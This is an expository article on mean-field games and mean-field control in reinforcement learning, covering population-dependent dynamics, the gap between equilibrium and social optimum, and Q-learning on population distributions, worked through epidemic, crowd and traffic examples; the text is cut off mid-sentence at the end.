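# Mean-Field Games and Mean-Field Control in Reinforcement Learning: How Population-Dependent Dynamics Complicate Planning and Exploration

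## Large populations as a reinforcement-learning problem

Mean-field games and mean-field control are problems about very large populations of similar agents, such as drivers on a road network, pedestrians in a station or traders in a market. Both represent the population by one typical agent and a probability distribution giving the share of agents in each state. The solution to a mean-field game is a policy that no agent can do better by abandoning if everyone else follows it. In mean-field control, the goal is to find the policy with the highest average return when everyone follows it.

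Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that looks for good policies by trial and error when the learner does not know how the environment responds. Its standard methods assume that the environment stays the same while the learner changes its behaviour. A large population breaks that assumption. When all the drivers in a city switch to a new route-finding rule, the traffic jams move, and travel times measured under the old rule are no longer accurate.

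### One agent: the Markov decision process

The usual model of a single decision-maker is the Markov decision process. At each step h the agent is in a state s, chooses an action a, collects a reward r_h(s, a), and moves to a new state s' with probability P_h(s' | s, a). The process runs for H steps, and H is the horizon. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy π gives the probability π_h(a | s) of each action at each step and state. Its return is the expected total reward:

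J(π) = E{ r_1(s_1, a_1) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H) }

The value function counts only what is still to come for an agent that stands in state s at step h:

V_h^π(s) = E{ r_h(s_h, a_h) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H), given s_h = s }

Writing V_h(s) for the best value that any policy can reach, the Bellman equation ties each step to the next:

V_h(s) = max over a of { r_h(s, a) + Σ_{s'} P_h(s' | s, a) V_{h+1}(s') }, with V_{H+1} = 0

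A planner can solve a finite-horizon problem by working backwards from the last step, where only the immediate reward counts, and recording the best action for every state at each step. With finitely many states and actions, this always yields a deterministic optimal policy (Guo and Laurière, 2026, *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*).

The calculation requires transition probabilities that are known and fixed. Reinforcement learning also requires them to be fixed, but they need not be known. The learner collects trajectories (each a record of the states, actions and rewards of one run) and makes its estimates from them. It explores by choosing policies that lead to states and actions on which it has little data.

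### From N agents to a distribution

Suppose now that N agents share the environment, and that each agent's rewards and transitions depend on what the others do. In general, each agent's policy must then take the states of all N agents as input. With 20 agents and 10 states per agent, there are 10^20 joint states, too many to list. Researchers in multi-agent learning call this problem the "curse of many agents". The best policy for each agent also depends on the policies of all the others, so it can change whenever theirs do. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, sought a simpler approach because the standard equilibrium strategies require every agent to know the states and parameters of every other.

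Two properties of the population lift much of the burden. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, call a game symmetric if every player faces the same rules, and anonymous if the effect of the others does not change when they swap places. It then no longer matters which agent is where. All that matters is how many agents are in each state, or equivalently the empirical distribution

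μ^N(s) = (number of agents in state s) / N

With 20 agents and 10 states, counting only how many agents are in each state reduces the 10^20 joint states to about ten million possible head counts. But with a thousand agents and the same 10 states, there are more than 10^21 possible head counts.

The remaining step is to let N go to infinity. If random events affect each agent independently, the fluctuations in each share shrink roughly like 1/√N, and in the limit the distribution follows a single deterministic path, which replaces the 10^21 head counts. Mathematicians call such results propagation of chaos. An agent that knows the path knows the distribution at every step, so its policy needs only its own state and the current step as inputs. The table that stores the policy is therefore the same size for a thousand agents as for a million.

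However, Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning in Mean Field Games* that such decentralised policies form a strictly smaller class and, in a finite game, generally lead to different equilibria. The infinite-population solution approximates the finite one, and how closely depends heavily on the model.

This leaves the representative agent, one member of an infinite population, which is too small to change the population state μ by its own choices but is still affected by it. Huang and colleagues described this asymmetry, in which an agent is strongly influenced by the population as a whole but not noticeably by any other individual.

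Two groups developed the idea at about the same time in the mid-2000s. The mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions named it by analogy with statistical mechanics, where physicists replace the forces between countless particles with one average field (Lasry and Lions, 2007, *Mean field games*). Huang, Malhamé and Caines, working in control engineering, drew on the same physics and called their version the Nash certainty equivalence principle. Economists, including Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Rosenthal in 1988, had already studied dynamic games with a continuum of anonymous players.

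The founding papers used continuous time and differential equations. *Discrete mean field games* (Gomes, Mohr and Souza, 2009) moved the theory to discrete time and finitely many states, the form reinforcement learning needs. In its model, agents choose their transition probabilities directly. In current models, which are slightly more general, an agent chooses an action and the environment determines the probabilities.

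### The mean-field decision process

The mean-field version of a Markov decision process adds one argument to each function. Rewards become r_h(s, a, μ) and transitions become P_h(s' | s, a, μ), where μ is the current population state. In some models the actions of the others matter as well as their states, and then the joint distribution ν over state-action pairs takes the place of μ. The population starts from a given distribution μ_1. If every agent follows policy π, the next population state comes from the flow equation:

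μ_{h+1}(s') = Σ_{s,a} μ_h(s) π_h(a | s) P_h(s' | s, a, μ_h)

To find the share of agents in s' at the next step, we split the share in each state by the actions those agents choose, move each portion according to the transition probabilities, and add up what arrives at s'. Repeating this from μ_1 gives the whole population flow μ^π.

In an epidemic model that Guo and Laurière describe, agents are either susceptible or infected, and they either socialise or keep their distance. A susceptible agent that socialises catches the disease with a probability proportional to the infected share, here 0.8 × μ(infected), and one that keeps its distance never does. An infected agent recovers with a fixed probability, say 0.3. If 10% of agents are infected and all susceptible agents socialise, the infected share at the next step is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 14.2%. If all susceptible agents keep their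 distance, it is 7%.

A susceptible agent that goes out at the second step has an 11.4% risk of infection in the first population and a 5.6% risk in the second. Its state and action are the same in both cases, but the transition probabilities differ because of what everyone else did a step earlier.

So the policy governs both the agent's own actions and μ, because all the other agents follow it too. Huang, He and Krause (2024), in *Model-Based RL for Mean-Field Games is not Statistically Harder …*, separate these roles by writing J(π̃; π) for the return of one agent that follows π̃ while the rest of the population follows π. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the return depends only on the agent's own policy, π̃.

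Dependence on the population flow μ prevents the problem from being solved by backward calculation alone. If μ is held fixed, the representative agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which the Bellman equation solves. But when everyone adopts the resulting policy π, the flow changes, and π was computed for the old flow. The Bellman equation runs backwards from the last step and needs μ at every step, while the flow equation runs forwards from the first step and needs π at every step, so neither can be solved first. Gomes and colleagues therefore treat the task as one with data at both ends, an initial distribution and a terminal cost, whereas single-agent control usually needs only the terminal cost.

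Learning from data is also difficult because a trajectory collected while the population follows π gives direct information only about transitions at the population states in μ^π. The set of possible population states is a continuum, even when each agent has only two possible states. Huang, Yardim and He (2023), in *On the Statistical Efficiency of Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, therefore describe exploration in this setting as a joint search over states, actions and distributions.

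### Where the population enters

How much of this trouble a model causes depends on which of its functions contain μ.

If neither the rewards nor the transitions depend on the population distribution, every agent faces the same ordinary Markov decision process and can ignore the others.

If only the rewards depend on μ, the population changes the reward for each path but not the effects of an agent's actions. Crowd motion is the standard example. Guo and Laurière put pedestrians on a grid, say ten squares by ten with a few walls. Each can step to a neighbouring square or stay, with some random noise. The reward favours a target location and penalises both movement and a high density of people on the agent's own square. Crowding does not change where a step north leads, so under a fixed policy one agent's path has the same probabilities whatever the others do. A learner that has estimated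 the transitions under one population can therefore reuse them under any other.

A model has population-dependent dynamics if its transitions depend on μ, whether or not its rewards do. Traffic is a natural example. In the same monograph's routing model, a driver's state is the current road link and the number of steps left before the car can move on, and the action is the next link. The waiting time on that link depends on the share of drivers already there, and the driver loses a point for every step before arrival. The reward does not depend directly on other drivers, so congestion acts only through the dynamics, and a travel time recorded on an empty road is a poor guide to the travel time on the same road at rush hour.

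Whether the population affects rewards or dynamics depends more on the model than on the situation being modelled. Laurière and colleagues note that a dense crowd may make walking more tiring or may slow pedestrians down. Modelling the extra effort makes rewards depend on the population but keeps the dynamics simple, while modelling the reduced speed makes the dynamics depend on the population, as they do for drivers. Many convergence proofs for mean-field games cover only the case where the population affects rewards but not dynamics.

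### Measuring the dependence

To say how strongly a model depends on μ, one first needs a distance between distributions. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event, and for a finite set of states it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(μ, μ') = ½ Σ_s |μ(s) − μ'(s)|

The distance runs from 0 to 1. Two populations with infected shares of 14.2% and 7% are 0.072 apart, which is the fraction of agents that would have to change state to turn one population into the other.

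The Lipschitz constants L_T and L_r bound how fast the model responds to a change of population. For every state, action and pair of population states,

TV( P_h(· | s, a, μ), P_h(· | s, a, μ') ) ≤ L_T · TV(μ, μ')

|r_h(s, a, μ) − r_h(s, a, μ')| ≤ L_r · TV(μ, μ')

In the epidemic model, L_T equals the infection coefficient, 0.8. In crowd motion, L_T is 0, and L_r is c if the crowding penalty is c times the density. When both constants are 0, the model reduces to single-agent reinforcement learning.

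Traffic shows how the condition can fail. Suppose a link takes three steps to cross when it holds less than 40% of the drivers and four steps otherwise. A few more drivers can push the load past the threshold and change the next state with certainty, so no finite L_T exists. The condition holds, with L_T = 5, if the probability of a four-step crossing instead rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the load goes from 30% to 50%. This matters because a mean-field game without Lipschitz continuity may have no equilibrium, as Yardim and colleagues observe. The 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues proves that at least one equilibrium exists when the constants are finite and the states and actions are discrete.

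The size of L_T matters because errors in the population state feed back into the dynamics. If two populations follow the same policy from slightly different starting distributions, the distance between them grows by a factor of at most 1 + L_T per step. The 1 accounts for the existing difference, and L_T accounts for the resulting difference in how the agents move, so the gap cannot grow when L_T = 0. Over 20 steps with L_T = 0.1, the factor is about 6.7, so a gap of 1% stays below 7%. With L_T = 0.5, the factor exceeds 3,000, and the bound becomes uninformative because total variation never exceeds 1. These are worst cases, and a particular model can be far more stable.

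Conventions differ between papers, which can mislead readers. Yardim, Goldman and He measure distance by the full sum of absolute differences, without the factor of one half. This leaves L_T unchanged but halves the constant for rewards. They also let each reward range from 0 to 1, so a return can reach H, while both papers led by Jiawei Huang scale rewards to at most 1/H and returns to at most 1. An error of 0.1 is therefore a much looser standard on Huang's scale. The 2024 paper imposes the Lipschitz condition only on population states that some policy can produce, which is weaker than imposing it on all distributions.

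### Finite horizon or steady state

Everything so far belongs to the finite-horizon formulation: a given starting distribution, H steps, and a policy and population state that may both change from step to step. Much of the literature uses a stationary formulation instead. The process there never ends, a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, and one policy π and one population state μ hold for all time. The population state has to reproduce itself:

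μ(s') = Σ_{s,a} μ(s) π(a | s) P(s' | s, a, μ)

Individual agents still move, but the share of agents in each state stays constant. Laurière and colleagues give the state of an economy and the shape of a flock of birds as cases where this assumption is reasonable. It also reduces computation, because there is one distribution to find instead of H.

A stationary solution gives the best behaviour towards a crowd that has already settled, but it leaves out how the crowd got there. This omission matters in crowd motion, where the main interest is how people move from an entrance to a target. An agent in a moving crowd generally needs a policy that depends on time, even if the rules never change, because a square that is packed now may be empty ten steps later.

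The stationary equation also omits the starting distribution, which can determine where the population ends up. Suppose everyone in the epidemic model always socialises. Two population states then stay unchanged from one step to the next, one with nobody infected and one with 62.5% infected, and both satisfy the stationary equation. Under the flow equation, a population that starts with 10% infected reaches about 61% within ten steps.

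Over a long enough horizon, the two formulations can agree. Gomes and colleagues fixed the population at an initial time and the terminal cost at a final time, and proved that the solution midway between them converges exponentially fast to a stationary one as the two times move apart. Their theorem requires a form of monotonicity, roughly that crowding raises an agent's costs. In their model the population also affects an agent only through costs, so the result covers crowds of the first kind but not traffic.

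## Equilibrium and social optimum in the same population

A mean-field game and a mean-field control problem can have the same states, actions, rewards and transitions, but their solutions usually differ. For example, drivers who each want the shortest trip will settle, if they settle at all, on routes that none of them can improve alone. A city planner who could assign every driver a route would instead try to minimize average travel time.

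### Two maximisations of one return

Both problems start from J(π̃; π), the return of one agent that follows π̃ while everyone else follows π. The others matter only through their population flow, so we can also write it as

J(π̃; μ^π) = E{ r_1(s_1, a_1, μ_1^π) + … + r_H(s_H, a_H, μ_H^π) }

The agent chooses actions using π̃, but its rewards and transition probabilities depend on μ^π. Setting π̃ = π gives J(π; μ^π), the average return when everyone follows π.

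In a mean-field game, the exploitability of π is the most that a lone agent can gain by abandoning it:

E_NE(π) = max over π̃ of { J(π̃; μ^π) } − J(π; μ^π)

Exploitability is never negative, because the agent can always stay with π. A policy with zero exploitability is a Nash equilibrium, and one with exploitability of at most ε is an ε-Nash equilibrium. A game may have several equilibria.

In mean-field control, the corresponding measure is the optimality gap, the shortfall from the best average return that any shared policy can reach:

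E_Opt(π) = max over π̃ of { J(π̃; μ^π̃) } − J(π; μ^π)

A policy with zero optimality gap is a social optimum. Huang, Yardim and He (2023) study both equilibrium and social optimum as learning targets, and the amount of data a learner needs can depend on which one it pursues.

The formulas differ only in the flow used to evaluate π̃. In the game, the flow stays fixed at μ^π during the maximisation, because one agent among infinitely many cannot change it. In control, the flow is μ^π̃, so each candidate policy is evaluated against the population it would create.

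Control is therefore an ordinary, though hard, optimisation problem over policies. An equilibrium is a fixed point, where the policy is a best response to the flow it generates. Another policy may still leave everyone better off. The average return at a social optimum is never lower than at an equilibrium, because the optimum is chosen from a set of policies that includes the equilibrium policy.

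### An epidemic with two decisions

Restricting Guo and Laurière's epidemic model to times 0, 1 and 2 makes it small enough to solve by hand. At time 0, 20% of agents are infected, and nobody recovers. At times 0 and 1, a healthy agent can either go out and catch the disease with probability equal to the current infected share, or keep its distance and avoid the risk for a penalty of 0.45. Being infected carries a penalty of 1 at time 1 and another 1 at time 2. Agents infected from the start therefore incur a penalty of 2 whatever anyone does. They have no reason to keep their distance, since doing so would only add to their penalty, and in this model their behaviour does not alter the risk to others.

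A healthy agent that goes out at time 1 has an expected cost equal to the infected share. That share is at most 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.36, even if every healthy agent went out at time 0. Distancing costs 0.45, so going out has the lower expected cost.

Now step back to time 0, and let x be the infected share at time 1. An agent that goes out has a 20% chance of paying 2 and an 80% chance of staying healthy and facing the risk x:

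going out: 0.20 × 2 + 0.80x = 0.40 + 0.80x

keeping distance: 0.45 + x

The cost of going out is lower by 0.05 + 0.20x, whatever x is. Going out is therefore a dominant choice at both times, best regardless of what the others do, and in the only equilibrium every healthy agent goes out twice. The infected share at time 1 is then 0.36, and an initially healthy agent's average cost is 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.36 = 0.688.

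Suppose instead that all healthy agents keep their distance at time 0 and go out at time 1. The infected share stays at 0.20 until then, so each healthy agent's cost is 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.65. No shared policy has a lower average cost. If a fraction p of the healthy agents goes out at time 0 and all go out at time 1, their average cost is 0.65 + 0.07p − 0.032p², which is lowest at p = 0. Distancing at time 1 only raises the cost, because 0.45 exceeds any possible infection risk.

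The plan gives everyone a lower cost than the equilibrium, but it is not stable. If one agent goes out at time 0 while the others stay at home, its cost is 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.56, which is 0.09 less than under the plan. Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2023), in *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa*, call such a gain, the most that one agent can save by abandoning the social optimum, the Price of Instability. In the terms above, it is the exploitability of the optimal policy.

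The table compares three policies. Exploitability and the optimality gap are averages over all agents, including the 20% whose costs never change, so they equal 0.8 times the corresponding cost differences for agents who start healthy.

| Policy for healthy agents | Cost if initially healthy | Exploitability | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go out at both times | 0.688 | 0 | 0.0304 |
| Keep distance, then go out | 0.65 | 0.072 | 0 |
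| Keep distance at both times | 0.90 | 0.272 | 0.20 |

A learning algorithm that drives exploitability to zero would reach the equilibrium in the top row, and one that drives the optimality gap to zero would reach the social optimum in the middle row.

### Where the difference comes from

In this example, μ affects the probability of infection but none of the rewards. Distancing gives a reward of −0.45 and a period of infection gives −1, however many others are infected. The whole gap between the equilibrium and the optimum therefore comes from population-dependent transitions. If the probability of infection stayed at 0.20 regardless of the infected share, going out twice would give an expected total reward of −0.56 and would be both the equilibrium and the optimum.

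The defector's gain of 0.09 does not include the harm to everyone else. In a population of N agents, one agent going out at time 0 adds 0.20 infected agents on average. Each additional infected agent raises the risk at time 1 by 1/N for each of the 0.80N agents who are still healthy. The total harm is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, nearly twice the defector's gain. As N grows, the harm to any particular agent approaches zero, but the total stays the same. This total does not affect the game's equilibrium because no single agent bears it, but it is included in the control objective because all agents move together.

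This harm requires two transitions, one to change the infected share and another for the new share to infect somebody. If the process stops at time 1, the only risk anyone faces is the initial 0.20. Going out then has a cost of 0.20 and distancing a cost of 0.45, both for one agent and for the whole population, so the gap disappears. The same would happen with any other costs, because the starting distribution is given and the rewards don't depend on μ, so J(π̃; μ^π) no longer depends on π.

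When rewards depend on the population, the equilibrium can differ from the social optimum even without state transitions. Laurière and colleagues describe a mean-field prisoner's dilemma in which each agent cooperates or defects. If a share c of agents cooperates, a cooperator receives 4c − 1 and a defector receives 4c. Defecting always yields 1 more, so in equilibrium everyone defects and receives 0, although each would receive 3 if everyone cooperated.

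### How large the gap can be

A fuller epidemic model shows the same conflict over a longer period. Elie, Hubert and Turinici (2020), in *Contact rate epidemic control of COVID-19*, simulated a 360-day outbreak in which 1% of people were infected at the start and recovery gave lasting immunity. Susceptible people continuously choose how much contact to have, and the infected share affects only their risk of infection, as in the two-decision example. The average cost per person was 211.33 in equilibrium, 12% less than with no precautions, and 200.25 when a planner set the contact rate for everyone.

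The selfish population began distancing earlier than the planner would have, but relaxed soon after the peak, when the planner would have continued. Its precautions lasted 96 days and about 60% of people caught the disease, compared with 151 days and 55% under the planner.

Elie and colleagues then limited each person to one period of distancing at a fixed level, and the equilibrium cost fell slightly, to 210.78. A single decision-maker in a fixed environment can never gain from having fewer options, but a restriction in a game also applies to everyone else, and each person can gain more from the change in others' behaviour than they lose from having fewer options themselves. The Braess paradox in traffic, where a new road can lengthen everyone's trip, is the same effect in reverse.

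A common summary of the gap is the price of anarchy, the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest social cost a planner could achieve. In *Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games*, Carmona, Graves and Tan (2018) adopted the measure from research on selfish routing. The ratio for the simulated outbreak is about 1.055 if the computed equilibrium is unique, which Elie and colleagues did not prove.

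Such ratios can depend on which agents are counted, and they are undefined when the denominator is zero. In the two-decision epidemic, the ratio is 1.058 for initially healthy agents but 1.033 for the whole population, because the unavoidable costs of those already infected enter both the numerator and the denominator. In the prisoner's dilemma, the corresponding ratio of rewards is 3/0. A difference such as the optimality gap avoids both problems, and *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria* (Cardaliaguet and Rainer, 2018) also uses the difference in social cost.

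### When the two solutions coincide

If neither rewards nor transitions depend on μ, then J(π̃; μ^π) is simply J(π̃), and the two maximisations are identical.

The equilibrium and the social optimum can also coincide when agents affect one another, but only under an unusual condition. Cardaliaguet and Rainer found the exact condition for a class of continuous-time games in which agents control their own movement and the population affects only their costs. Let F(s, μ) be the part of the cost that depends on the population distribution μ. When a few agents, drawn evenly from the whole population, move to state s, F changes for agents elsewhere. An efficient equilibrium exists from every starting distribution exactly when these changes average to zero across the population for every s and μ, so that any harm to some agents is matched by an equal total benefit to others.

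Few standard models satisfy this condition. If F is a sum of smooth pairwise effects between agents, the condition holds only when F does not depend on the population. The theorem does not cover the epidemic, where the population affects the transitions. Cardaliaguet and Rainer expected their lower bound on the inefficiency to be hard to extend to more complex dynamics.

Potential games are a special class in which finding an equilibrium becomes an optimisation problem, though generally not the planner's. In the definition of Guo and Laurière, transitions do not depend on the population, and the population-dependent part of the reward is the derivative of a single function, the potential:

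F(s, a, ν) = ∂Φ(ν) / ∂ν(s, a)

When a small group of agents switches to another action, the potential changes at the same rate as the rewards those agents receive from the interaction. So if a population state maximises the potential plus the agents' other rewards, no agent can gain by deviating, and the state is an equilibrium.

Two roads show why this equilibrium can still be inefficient. If a share m of drivers takes road A, the trip there lasts m hours. Road B takes half an hour longer than the share of drivers on it, or 0.5 + (1 − m) hours. In equilibrium the two times are equal, which gives m = 0.75 and a trip of 45 minutes for everyone. Since travel time is a cost, the equilibrium minimises the corresponding potential,

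½m² + ½(1 − m)² + ½(1 − m)

whereas the average travel time is

m² + (1 − m)² + ½(1 − m)

The potential gives congestion half the weight it has in the average travel time, because it leaves out the delay each driver causes others. The average travel time is lowest at m = 0.625, where it is about 43 minutes. Drivers on road B would then need 52.5 minutes and those on road A 37.5, so some drivers on B would switch to A.

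*Connections between Mean-Field Game and Social Welfare Optimization* (2017) also relates equilibria to optimisation problems and uses this relation to study their existence, uniqueness and efficiency. The computational benefit does not require the equilibrium to be socially optimal.

### Which problem suits which application

A mean-field game suits agents who choose for themselves, such as commuters picking a route. Its solution predicts stable behaviour. If a navigation service recommended the socially optimal routes instead, some drivers could do better by ignoring its advice.

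A regulator needs the equilibrium to predict what people will do and the optimum as a target. The regulator must then change incentives so that people choose the target behaviour themselves. Cho (2020), in *Mean-Field Game Analysis of SIR Model with Social Distancing*, compares the equilibrium and the optimum to find the conditions under which public intervention would be most effective.

In the two-decision epidemic, a fee for going out at time 0 can do this, but the defector's gain of 0.09 is a poor guide to the size needed. If everyone else goes out, the infected share at time 1 rises to 0.36, and the advantage of going out grows to 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.36 = 0.122. With a fee of 0.10, the optimal plan is an equilibrium, but so is everyone going out and paying the fee. If the population starts in this bad equilibrium, no agent gains by switching to distancing alone. Any fee above 0.122 makes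 distancing the better choice whatever the others do, so a fee of 0.16, equal to the harm calculated above, is large enough.

Carmona and colleagues construct incentives for a general class of continuous-time games. One construction changes the agents' costs so that the equilibrium cost equals the planner's, and another makes the agents behave exactly as the planner would prescribe. They also study games in which each agent's objective is a weighted mixture of individual and social cost, so that a regulator can raise the social weight gradually when costs cannot change abruptly.

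Real policies usually don't control each person's contacts. *A social structure description of epidemics propagation with the mean field game* (2022) treats lockdowns as a way to approach the social optimum without that control. In its simulations, the best lockdown left fewer young people and working-age adults infected than the social optimum did, but it left more retired people infected.

Mean-field control is the natural choice for a fleet of robots with a single operator. The robots carry out whatever policy they receive, so it does not matter that one could do better by deviating. If several companies run large fleets in the same warehouse or airspace, each can coordinate its own robots but not its competitors'. Laurière and colleagues mention mean-field-type games as models for this mixed case. In these games, a finite number of players each solve a control problem while competing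 with the others.

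## Mean-field control: planning with the population distribution as the state

A planner can solve a mean-field control problem by working backwards from the last step, as in the single-agent case, if the Bellman equation is defined over population distributions instead of an individual agent's states.

### Why one agent's state is not enough

The single-agent Bellman equation gives the best action in state s when future population distributions are held fixed. In mean-field control, holding them fixed is wrong because all agents in state s switch actions together, which changes those distributions.

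In the two-decision epidemic, for any fixed infected share at time 1, a healthy agent does better by going out at time 0 than by distancing. The single-agent equation therefore selects going out even if we set that share to 0.20, its value under the socially optimal plan. A planner has to compare the two options at the shares they produce, 0.36 for going out and 0.20 for distancing, and distancing is then better. Updating the share to match the selected policy and solving again leads straight to the equilibrium instead of the social optimum.

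The planner cannot choose the action for each state separately either, because agents in every state contribute to the next distribution. For example, in a model where infected agents could isolate and infect nobody, the best action for healthy agents would depend on whether infected agents isolated. At each step, the planner therefore chooses a decision rule, which gives the probability d(a | s) of every action in every state.

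### The lifted problem

These changes turn control into a new Markov decision process with the planner as its only decision-maker. Its state is the population distribution μ and its action is a decision rule d. The reward is the population average

r̄_h(μ, d) = Σ_{s,a} μ(s) d(a | s) r_h(s, a, μ)

and the transition is the flow equation, now written as a function of μ and d:

Φ_h(μ, d)(s') = Σ_{s,a} μ(s) d(a | s) P_h(s' | s, a, μ)

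The next distribution depends only on the current distribution and the chosen rule, so the Markov property holds. Researchers call this the lifted problem, or mean-field Markov decision process. If W_h(μ) is the best average return still obtainable from distribution μ at step h, the Bellman equation is

W_h(μ) = max over d of { r̄_h(μ, d) + W_{h+1}(Φ_h(μ, d)) }, with W_{H+1} = 0

The planner can now calculate backward without knowing the flow in advance, because W_{h+1} has a value for every distribution, including those the population never reaches.

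In the epidemic, the infected share i is the only number needed to describe the population. At time 1, it is best for all healthy agents to go out if i is below 0.45. The infected agents then contribute 2i to the average cost and the healthy ones contribute (1 − i)i, for a total of 3i − i². At time 0, with i = 0.20, going out raises the share to 0.36, and the total cost is 3 × 0.36 − 0.36² = 0.9504. Distancing at time 0 costs 0.45 × 0.80 = 0.36 and leaves the share at 0.20, so the time-1 cost is 0.56 and the total is 0.92. The difference is 0.0304, the optimality gap found earlier for going out twice.

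If 10% are infected at time 0, the same calculation gives a cost of 0.534 for going out and 0.695 for distancing, so the planner should let people go out. The best rule changes when the initial infected share reaches about 18%.

With an infinite horizon and a discount factor γ, one value function W serves for all time:

W(μ) = max over d of { r̄(μ, d) + γ W(Φ(μ, d)) }

Carmona and Laurière (2026) prove in *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* that the map from W to the right-hand side is a contraction, which means it multiplies the distance between any two value functions by at most γ. Applying it repeatedly therefore converges to the only solution from any starting guess. With γ = 0.9, the error falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 applications. The proof requires bounded rewards and mild continuity conditions, but not monotonicity or an upper limit on L_T or L_r.

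An optimal planner in the lifted problem can always choose a rule without randomising, but the rule may have to make individual agents randomise their actions, which is never necessary in an ordinary finite Markov decision process. If all agents stand on one square and the planner wants half of them on the next, a deterministic rule fails because it sends them all to the same place. The same difficulty arises in a test by Carmona and Laurière, where a population on a line of 11 squares has to form a given bell-shaped distribution and generally cannot do so without individual randomisation.

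### The price of the lift

A computer cannot store W for a continuum of distributions. The simplest remedy is to restrict shares to multiples of, say, 1/20 and round each new distribution to the nearest grid point. The table shows the size of the problem when each agent has 3 actions and the planner uses deterministic rules.

| States per agent | Grid points | Decision rules | Pairs of grid point and rule |
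|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10,626 | 243 | 2.6 million |
| 10 | 10,015,005 | 59,049 | 591 billion |

A single agent with 10 states and 3 actions has only 30 state-action pairs. Halving the grid step to 1/40 raises the number of grid points for 10 states from ten million to about two billion. Randomised rules require even more computation. If action probabilities are multiples of 1/4, there are 15 possible mixtures in each state and 15^10, or about 577 billion, decision rules.

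The grid points correspond exactly to the ways 20 agents can be distributed across the states, so for 20 agents the lift gives no smaller a state space than counting the agents in each state. But the same grid can also be used for a million agents. Function approximation can avoid the grid, but learning optimal control still takes exponentially many trajectories in the worst case.

### Q-learning on distributions

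Q-learning finds good actions without a model of the environment. It stores an estimate Q of the return from each state-action pair and corrects it after every observed transition. In the lifted problem, the pair is (μ, d). After the population moves to μ' with average reward r, the learner makes the update

Q(μ, d) ← (1 − η) Q(μ, d) + η { r + γ max over d' of Q(μ', d') }

where η, the learning rate, determines how far one observation moves the estimate.

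Carmona, Laurière and Tan (2019), in *Model-Free Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning*, recast mean-field control as a decision process whose state is the population distribution. They proposed two methods for learning its Q-function by trial and error and tested the methods on problems in computer security and swarm motion.

Gu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL*, estimated values between the stored points by kernel regression, which averages the values at nearby points. The number of samples in their guarantee is polynomial in 1/ε and log(1/δ), where ε is the allowed error and δ the allowed probability of failure. Earlier algorithms for cooperating agents needed a number of samples exponential in N, the number of agents. However, the degree of the polynomial grows with the number of states |S|, because covering the distributions over those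 states with points ε apart takes about (1/ε)^(|S|−1) points.

Carmona and Laurière give explicit rates for the table with rounding. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q-value is accurate to within

ε + C × (grid radius for distributions + grid radius for action probabilities)

More data reduces ε, but only a finer grid reduces the other term. The theorem assumes that the average reward, the flow map Φ and the optimal value function are Lipschitz continuous, and that the learner updates every table entry at least once in any T consecutive updates.

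Population-dependent dynamics affect whether the optimal value function is Lipschitz in μ, as assumed. It is if γ times the Lipschitz constant of Φ is below 1. In total variation, that constant is at most 1 + L_T, so γ(1 + L_T) < 1 is sufficient. With L_T = 0.5, this requires γ < 2/3. When the condition fails, the optimal value function still exists, but it may change more sharply with μ. If it is only Hölder continuous with exponent p < 1, the rounding error shrinks like the grid radius to the power p, so the same accuracy requires a finer grid.

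The number of updates in the theorem grows with T as T^(3+1/κ) + T^(1/(1−κ)), where κ, between ½ and 1, controls how fast the learning rate falls. The best choice, κ ≈ 0.77, gives growth of about T^4.3. T is at least the number of table entries, so for 5 states and 3 actions the guarantee requires more than 10^27 updates, even ignoring the other factors. That many updates is sufficient, but far fewer can be enough in practice.

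In Carmona and Laurière's main test, a planner protects a large network of computers, each defended or undefended and infected or healthy. For each of these four states, the planner decides whether computers should switch their protection on or off. The planner incurs a penalty of 0.3 for defended computers and 0.5 for infected ones, and the infection rate rises with the infected share. When the population distribution is rounded to a grid with step 1/30, the value table covers 5,456 distributions and 16 decision rules, or 87,296 entries. Under all three training schemes, the planner learned to steer the computers to the same steady distribution, although rounding made the paths differ from a reference solution. A pair of neural networks, one proposing a rule for each population distribution and the other estimating the rule's value, worked without a grid and came closer to the reference.

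The test requires little long-range planning. The tabular version has γ = 0.25, so a cost three steps ahead counts for less than 2% of the same cost now.

Exploration also changes in the lifted problem. A single agent can explore by sometimes choosing an action at random. If every member of an infinite population does this independently, the random choices average out, and the population still follows one deterministic path. To reach other distributions, the planner has to pick a decision rule at random and give everyone the same rule, which Carmona and Laurière call common randomisation.

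Even with common randomisation, the learner may not visit every grid point, because some points may be unreachable under any rule. If a simulator can start from any distribution, the learner can go through the table in order, and T equals the number of entries. Without such a simulator, the learner has to choose policies that lead to informative distributions. One way to do this is optimistic exploration, which favours policies that might still turn out well.

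### Who observes the distribution, and what happens with N agents

The learner in these algorithms observes μ directly. Carmona and Laurière assume this for simplicity and note that a real planner would more likely observe a distorted version, such as the distribution of a finite number of agents.

After training, what information is needed depends on how the population carries out the policy. If a central planner observes μ and broadcasts a decision rule, each agent needs only its own state to follow it. Without a planner, every agent has to observe μ and apply a policy π(a | s, μ). If the starting distribution is known and the random events affecting agents are all independent, nobody has to observe μ, because the planner can compute its path in advance and give agents the best rule for each step as an ordinary time-dependent policy.

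With N agents, the real distribution strays from that path. After one step of independent moves, its expected total variation distance from the predicted distribution is at most

½ √( (|S| − 1) / N )

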